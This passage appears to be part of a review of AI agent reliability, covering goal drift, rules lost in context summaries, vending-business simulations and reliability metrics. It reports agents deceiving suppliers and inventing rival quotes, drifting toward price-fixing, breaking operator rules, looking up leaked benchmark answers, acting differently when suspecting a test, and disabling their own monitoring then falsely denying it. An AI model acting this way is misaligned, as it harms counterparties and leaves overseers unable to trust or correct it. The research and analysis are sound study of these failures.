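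Measured recovery rates are far below 90%. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which Rahman and colleagues found a mistake. Zhao and colleagues report that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, but this figure excludes failed runs. If every failed run also contained an error, about 27% of runs with an error succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tested agents operating ordinary computer programs, the model Kimi-K3 recovered unaided from 12% of failure states.

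With the same q and b, recovery shares of 12% to 30.5% give an expected 134 to 164 steps, not much more than the 120 with no recovery. These studies define recovery by the outcome of a whole run or attempt, so they only roughly match the model. Recovery also depends on the agent's surroundings. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered without noticing their mistakes, because test results and error messages steered them back. They also found that agents in a computer terminal noticed mistakes more often but stayed stuck. The robot results suggest that the newest models may recover much more often when they get clear feedback.

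The model also assumes that r stays the same however long an error has lasted. In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts went on for 12. Perhaps errors become harder to fix as more work depends on them, as self-conditioning would predict. Or perhaps agents fix the easy errors quickly, leaving the hard ones, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard rate appear to fall.

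## How goals and instructions lose their hold over time

An agent can have its facts right and still stop doing what its operator wants. For example, a company might have an agent that keeps the office kitchen stocked cheaply and may buy only from approved suppliers. After three months without problems, it orders from a supplier that isn't approved. At least four processes could have led to this order, and it would look the same in the accounts in each case.

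| Process | What happened in the kitchen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The goal changed | Messages from staff persuaded the agent that variety matters more than the list | The rule is still in the agent's context, but the agent acts against it |
| The instruction disappeared | Software shortened the context and left out the rule | Put the rule back, and the agent obeys it |
| A measure replaced the goal | Managers judge the agent by cost per item, and this supplier is the cheapest | Change the measure, and the orders change |
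| The world changed | The company dropped the supplier last week, and the agent has the old list | Compare the agent's list with the current one |

### The stock-trading experiments

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal its operator gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. A language model managed the fund's shares, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each share suited only one of the two goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

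The drift score compares a run under pressure with a calm run by the same model. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the calm run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared with a stricter prompt, in which the goal was described as the agent's "one and only goal" and the agent was instructed to ignore the other goal.

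The high scores are therefore doubtful evidence of a changed goal. A fund manager whose stakeholders complain about pollution might reasonably think that a brief instruction to make profits leaves some room for those concerns, whereas the stricter prompt left none.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first as a means to cutting emissions, then switch to cutting them on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold.

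Context length alone explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. When they replaced the agent's own answers with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense answers. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which resembles the self-conditioning described in the previous section. However, most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. The drift score is also imprecise here, because an agent that copies nonsense and buys nothing scores high without pursuing any other goal.

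### Newer models that take over a drifting run

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a strict prompt and models from 2025. None of these models drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, with GPT-4o mini's portfolio and the full record of its drift. In a separate test, a model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal.

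| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After its own prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
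| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal after its prompt changed. In the hardest takeover, which followed a 32-step detour towards the other goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones GPT-4o mini had bought.

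Menon and colleagues count those leftover shares as drift, since their prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including shares they already held. This is a failure for the fund's owner, but it is weaker evidence that the agent adopted another goal, because its new purchases served the right one. The prompt's wording also mattered, as GPT-5 mini drifted after a takeover only when the prompt left out the sentence about existing shares. All the takeovers under pressure began from a single GPT-4o mini run, so the ranking of models may partly depend on that run.

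The effect was much smaller in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after a takeover. The prompt told agents to put insured patients first, and deaths among the critically ill created pressure to do otherwise. But an agent counted as drifting if it moved a dying patient ahead of an insured one, which most people would want it to do. Goal drift measures how closely an agent follows its prompt, even when the prompt states the intended purpose poorly.

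The same difficulty affects *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When told to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required the check, the model hardly ever broke it in response to comments about speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke its rules more readily when comments appealed to privacy or security than when they argued against them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exported personal data without anonymising it when comments said that this would improve the data.

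Violations rose over time, but the agents had also read more hostile comments, so the experiment can't show whether time or the comments caused the increase. Some of the comments claimed to come from the legal department. An employee who read such a notice would probably stop and ask, but an agent that can't ask has to guess which instruction its employer would now prefer.

These results cover models from 2025 and earlier. They suggest that direct pressure on a clearly stated goal has become a minor problem, while handing a new agent a long, flawed record remains risky.

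### Rules that disappear from a summary

In all these experiments, the agent could still read its goal. But a context holds a limited amount of text, so the surrounding software often replaces older turns with a short summary. Engineers call this compaction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether rules survive it. An agent received a rule during a conversation, such as never to send email outside the company. It then did a long stretch of harmless work before getting a request that would break the rule. The table gives the share of runs, across nine rules, in which the agent broke the rule it had been given.

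| | All seven models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule at all | 47% | 37% | 56% | 44% |
| Rule in full context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After compaction | 30% | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Rule copied back in after compaction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since DeepSeek's rate was higher after compaction than with no rule. Each condition had 27 runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

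The evidence that models break rules because summaries omit them is much stronger. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when its long context still contained it. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when a summary left the rule out, and in none after Chen added the rule back to the same summary. GLM-5.1 had seemed immune mainly because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries of five company rules, it broke them 53% of the time.

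Chen slightly overstates the conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not. With the same DeepSeek summaries, the violation rate was 93% with DeepSeek as the agent and 33% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some agents are evidently more cautious than others even without the rule.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models usually refuse to break the general norms anyway, so an operator mainly loses the rules that the model could not have known without being told. A safety test that covers only the general norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

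Violation rates depend heavily on the set-up. Chen forced compaction with a word limit, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Rules in the system prompt survived because the software did not compact that part. With LangMem, a widely available summarising tool, DeepSeek broke the rules in 19 of 20 runs (95%).

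Constraint pinning, Chen's term for copying the rule back in after each compaction, adds about 47 tokens and did not stop agents from doing permitted work. It requires a rule that someone can quote, so the software can't pin a preference that the agent has picked up from several small corrections. Such losses are easy to miss because a rule may play no part in the work until the agent breaks it, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

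Compaction doesn't always lose important information. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without a working memory that the model rewrote after every step. The memory had fixed sections for the goal, finished work, computed values and open questions. On one set of tasks, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values at each rewrite. Average accuracy changed by at most two points for any group of models.

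This study did not test standing rules, so it does not contradict Chen's. Together they suggest that a summary keeps the kinds of information it is designed to include, and a place for rules would be easy to add.

Sourati and colleagues found a different problem. With compaction, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs on the same tasks reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none without it. In one run, the agent had recorded the right answer by its ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it, even though both the goal and the answer were in its memory.

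### Vending machines and the pursuit of a score

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests models over a much longer run by having them operate a vending machine business, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. *The Horizon Gap* reports that in the original 2025 version, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. In one, a Claude model tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI. The collapses showed no clear link to the context filling up, so lost instructions are probably not the main explanation.

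In the second version of Vending-Bench, the model starts with $500 and the simulation lasts a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and now scores models only on their final bank balance. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

Models have become much better at keeping to a goal over time. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

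Some of the money came from methods few owners would approve of. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers. In a version of the test where several models compete, it recognised that fixing prices might be illegal but later moved towards a similar scheme anyway. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for.

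The agents pursued the balance in their instructions, which was a poor measure of a well-run business, so goal drift isn't needed to explain their behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this earlier model showed no deception of the kind seen in previous Claude models, but also earned much less than they had. An operator choosing by balance alone would therefore have passed over the better-behaved model. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive bargaining in the next model.

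In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in a San Francisco office from mid-2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Claude was supposed to make money by stocking what the staff wanted, but Anthropic reported that it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked nicely. After a customer pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers were staff, Claude announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

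The shop's instructions had not changed, so this resembles the drift that Arike and colleagues produced with stakeholder emails. They found that pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to a model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. A shopkeeper gets requests for help all day, and these can appeal to the same training.

Anthropic later used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of its stock and customers, and added a second agent as chief executive. It reported that weeks with a loss became rare. But Futurism describes a similar pair of agents in a newspaper's offices that started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran up heavy losses. A supervisor built on the same kind of model may well give in to the same requests.

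The latest results show how hard it is to choose a good score. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test with real money, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money in 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so scoring by profit over three days favoured doing almost nothing.

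A low score can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model suspected that it was being tested and remembered details of the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its low balance may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed to be real.

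### Answers that outlast their data

An agent can also fail by carrying on as before, as the regulatory assistant did when its document store went out of date. This can happen even when the agent's goal, instructions and score are all fine.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that relies on an outdated record it created itself. An investigator asks how many accounts had links to a suspicious account during March. The agent queries a database, correctly answers 343 and saves the answer. On 10 March someone corrects an error in the data, but the agent later copies the saved figure, now outdated, into a fraud report.

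A better model would not necessarily help, because nothing in the saved answer shows that the data have changed. Zhang proposes storing each answer with a record of the data and software versions used to produce it, so that the database can mark the answer as possibly out of date before anyone reuses it. Repeating the agent's instructions would not solve this problem, and a more current database would not have stopped Claude from giving discounts.

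### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An operator who sees an agent fail will want to know whether it would fail in the same way again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this into a measurement by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the kitchen agent should order 100 cartons of milk. One version always orders 110, and another orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first version's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

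The two versions need different remedies. Averaging four independent orders from the erratic version would cut its expected squared error from 100 to 25. Averaging any number of orders from the consistent version would still give 110 cartons, so someone has to find out why it orders ten too many. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same.

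The main measure is incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions generally take longer, but incoherence was also higher among longer attempts at the same question than among shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

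Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable overall.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The early Vending-Bench collapses fit this prediction well, but the deception of suppliers doesn't, because it recurred across several models and helped the score each time. They base the prediction on tasks with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions and unit tests. They also expect that where people specify the goal badly, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve.

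Consistent errors also don't prove that an agent has a wrong goal. Chen tested a common piece of agent software that deletes the oldest messages. It deleted the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke the rule in all 20 runs. These errors are pure bias, and restoring one sentence fixes them. An outdated supplier list would produce equally consistent errors.

These causes are harder to tell apart outside an experiment, because an incident there usually happens only once. During 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In October, ABC News reported two of them in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their assigned work, but that it had no satisfying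 explanation.

Over-persistence and a changed goal lead to the same action in such a case, but should lead to different behaviour in others. An over-persistent agent should remove whatever blocks its task and leave monitoring alone when it isn't in the way, whereas an agent that wants to avoid oversight should interfere with monitoring even when doing so doesn't help with the task. To tell them apart, investigators could restore the agent to a point shortly before the incident, vary whether the monitoring blocks the work, and run it many times. The agent's own account is less useful, since one of the agents falsely denied what it had done.

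## Measuring behavioural reliability

Running an agent on the same task repeatedly can reveal much about its reliability that a single average success rate hides. Suppose two customer service agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. One always fails on refunds for group bookings, which make up a tenth of requests, and succeeds on everything else. The other has a 90% chance of success on every request. The first agent's operator can send group refunds to a person and leave the rest to the agent, but the second agent's operator can't do this because every request is equally likely to fail.

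An average also counts a misspelt name and a deleted booking as one failure each. METR's time horizons share both limitations because they are based on average success rates.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures use repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

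pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table applies them to the two customer service agents.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on group refunds, every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 90% chance on every request | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

pass@k suits work where someone can cheaply check several attempts and keep a good one, such as a short program with thorough tests. pass^k is more relevant to an agent that acts without review, because each customer gets only one attempt.

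To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c,k)/C(n,k), and average it over the tasks. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, the share is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

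The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

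A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is consistently bad at the task. Separating the two requires other measures.

### The Princeton framework

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser, Arvind Narayanan and four colleagues at Princeton University, proposes twelve measures of reliability. The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They present their metrics as a practical way to measure reliability, not as a new definition of it. The classical definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they argue that agents do not yet have any of these.

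| Dimension | Metric | What the metric compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs |
| Consistency | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in repeated runs |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions in repeated runs |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in repeated runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
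| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Each stated confidence and the result of that run |
| Safety | Compliance | Runs with and without a broken rule |
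| Safety | Harm | How severe the violations are when they occur |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency for one task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. No successes also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

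The preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. It divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), which the researchers thought was the largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1. But they had calculated the variance with the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − K/(K − 1), or −0.25 with five runs. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, the software replaced these negative scores with zero, so four successes in five runs counted as no more consistent than three. As a result, the preprint's outcome consistency was only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the error, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

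The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly, and with three runs it scores 0.33. Scores therefore can't be compared directly between studies that use different numbers of runs.

The two action metrics can also disagree. If an agent searches, reads and books in one run, then reads, searches and books in another, the mix of actions is the same in both runs and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three positions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. For resources, the score is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource.

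Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each run how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration compares the average confidence with the actual success rate in groups of runs with similar confidence. An agent that is always 70% confident and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its answers are no help in finding the failures. Discrimination measures that ability. It takes every pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines both qualities:

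1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A confidence of 90% earns 0.99 if the run succeeded and 0.19 if it failed.

Safety multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

On customer service tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, for a compliance score of 0.936. The violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, for a harm score of 0.400. The resulting safety score is 0.96, which looks reassuring even though most of the violations were not trivial. A language model judges the violations, so its mistakes affect the score.

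The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final paper covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web research, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

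The protocol called for five runs of each task, with the model's adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, injected tool failures, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their consistency changed little. On GAIA, their ability to tell their own successes from their failures did not clearly improve. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, which Narayanan's group suggests is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

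The dashboard's newest results follow the same pattern. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Results on τ-bench are better, as the university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show.

| τ-bench score | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
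| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The change in outcome consistency is tiny. Both models' figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, since 60.3% is 47 successes in 78 runs and 79.5% is 62. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, a difference of one task.

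Predictability accounts for most of the overall gain, but higher accuracy alone could explain about half of the rise in predictability. An agent that reported its average success rate, a, as its confidence after every run would get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). That is 0.761 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.837 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 did worse than this strategy, and GPT-5.5 did very slightly better.

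The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability may also exaggerate the gap, because accuracy had far more room to rise. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and most models were already near the maximum for robustness. Even the dashboard's least accurate agent overall, at 16.7%, scores 0.92 on it.

The test for tool failures was also mild. It triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore return a fault to the agent. High scores on this test are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a long outage.

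The evidence is stronger for individual measures, especially consistency and discrimination on GAIA, where models had plenty of room to improve but mostly did not.

Even those results depend on a sound benchmark. The Princeton researchers found that some agents had access to a file containing the GAIA answers, and that agents often went directly to websites hosting copies of them. Looking up an answer would make an agent seem both accurate and consistent, and the researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. Wrong answer keys can instead make an agent seem overconfident when it is confident in a correct answer that is marked wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent.

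### Whether high accuracy makes the rest unimportant

Good enough models might make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan name this as one way they could be wrong in *New Paper*, an essay about the project. If an agent is 99% accurate, people might tolerate the remaining 1% of failures even if nobody can predict them.

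The corrected consistency formula gives the objection some support. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues write that they designed their metrics so that improving accuracy would not automatically improve reliability. This is only partly true of outcome consistency, because sufficiently high accuracy guarantees high consistency.

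They reply that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, and that agents based on language models are not on track to get there. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day fails ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and once every hundred days at 99.999%.

The essay does not derive these thresholds, and no single threshold would suit every task. One failure a day is tolerable if the system refunds $5 too much, but not if it deletes a customer database. The number of failures an operator can accept depends on how much harm each one does and whether somebody can undo it. The objection is reasonable for minor, reversible mistakes and for work that a person reviews before it takes effect. It is weak where one failure can be catastrophic, because accuracy does not measure severity. An accuracy figure also applies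 only to the conditions of the test, and tests of prompt robustness show that accuracy can fall when users phrase the same requests differently.

Neither side can settle the matter with current benchmarks. Scores on GAIA and τ-bench are far below 99.9%, and demonstrating a rate that high would take many more runs than these studies included.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider whether reliability is improving quickly in absolute terms. If the current trend continued in a straight line, reliability would reach 100% in about three years. They reject this forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. That is plausible for a failure rate, but their overall score averages three different kinds of measure, so a score of 0.99 would not mean one failure in a hundred. Neither forecast therefore has a clear meaning in terms of failures.

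### Why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time

The Princeton scores show that outcomes vary but reveal little about why. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes on OSWorld: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of strategy between runs. Their main measure was pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

They also counted how many tasks became consistently solved after each change and how many no longer were. This paired count reveals offsetting changes that leave pass^3 the same, such as 20 tasks improving while 20 others get worse.

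A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models and prevented other requests on the same server from affecting their calculations. With these changes, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three agents still had some tasks that they completed on one attempt and failed on another.

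Small differences on the screen may explain part of this. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the computer's display between runs, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's score barely changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading program would check. In other tests, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries. Some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others received specific feedback from a simulated user who knew why the grading program had rejected their work.

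| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries, success or failure only | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions was about as good as several retries without an explanation. This suggests that some apparent unreliability comes from the task. If someone asks for a "summary of the sales file" and the grader accepts only a table, an agent that sometimes writes a paragraph instead seems erratic, even though both answers are sensible.

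However, the gain partly reflects higher average success rather than greater consistency. Dividing pass^3 by the average success rate gives a rough measure of consistency alone. With clarified instructions, this ratio rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but stayed at about 70% for Kimi. The clarifications also drew on the grading program, which real users do not have. A user who knows exactly what they want could give similar instructions, but many people discover what they want only when they see a wrong result.

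Evidence that giving agents a plan makes them more reliable is mixed. In one test, the smaller agents reused a single plan in every run, with random choices still switched off. Compared with the ordinary setting, pass^3 improved clearly for OpenCUA, slightly for UI-TARS-1.5 and not at all for Qwen. In another test, the researchers started from the clarified instructions and refined a plan over two rounds. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. A fixed plan helps only if it is good, since an agent can also follow a bad plan consistently.

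The three causes overlap, because an agent may change its strategy precisely when its instructions are ambiguous. The experiments show that each cause can matter, but they can't show what share of the failures each one caused.

### Consistently wrong answers and slow change

An agent can score well on most of these measures while being of little use. The GAIA table on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page includes an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent with 79.2% accuracy. Another agent has only 25.7% accuracy but an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.79. Knowing that this agent's failures are fairly predictable is useful, but it is not reason enough to use the agent. Narayanan's group therefore recommends reporting reliability alongside accuracy, and warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while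 pursuing a goal its user does not share.

Accuracy corrects for this only if the answer key reflects the purpose. The regulatory assistant that still reads the superseded 72-hour rule would give the same answer in five runs and under five phrasings, probably with high confidence. If the test's answer key dated from February, the assistant would get full marks.

The tests are also very short. Runs on GAIA stop after ten minutes and runs on τ-bench after five. Each repetition is a new attempt at the same task, so five runs sample the agent's behaviour under nearly the same conditions. They can't reveal a rule that disappears after the fourth summary, a clock error that matters after 20 hours, or an AI shopkeeper that gradually gives in to requests for discounts. A trial of several months would need a persistent environment, realistic interruptions and a way to score partial success, which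 Narayanan's group lists as future work.

Repeating the same tests every month would catch some changes, such as a model update that makes the agent less consistent. It would catch a change in the world only if someone also updated the tasks and the answers.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues that systems that act on the world or keep a memory also need tests of recoverability (roughly, whether they can return to a sound state) and governability (roughly, whether people can keep control of them). The twelve metrics mostly leave these out. For example, they measure whether an agent succeeded after a tool failure, but not whether it could restore a file it had wrongly changed.

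The review also warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the judge and the surrounding software. An agent that seems more reliable may simply suit the chosen tasks better. The Princeton study used one software set-up per benchmark, so an operator who runs an agent in different software and on different work would have to repeat the measurements there.

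## What testing before deployment can establish

Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Operators have to test an agent to confirm such a rate before relying on it, but even a perfect result supports a weaker claim than they might expect.

### The limit after a test without failures

Suppose a system fails each run independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

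(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A test without failures puts an upper limit on an agent's true failure rate. If the rate were above this limit, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every run successfully. After 100 successful runs the limit is 3%, and an agent that fails one run in 50 would pass such a test 13% of the time.

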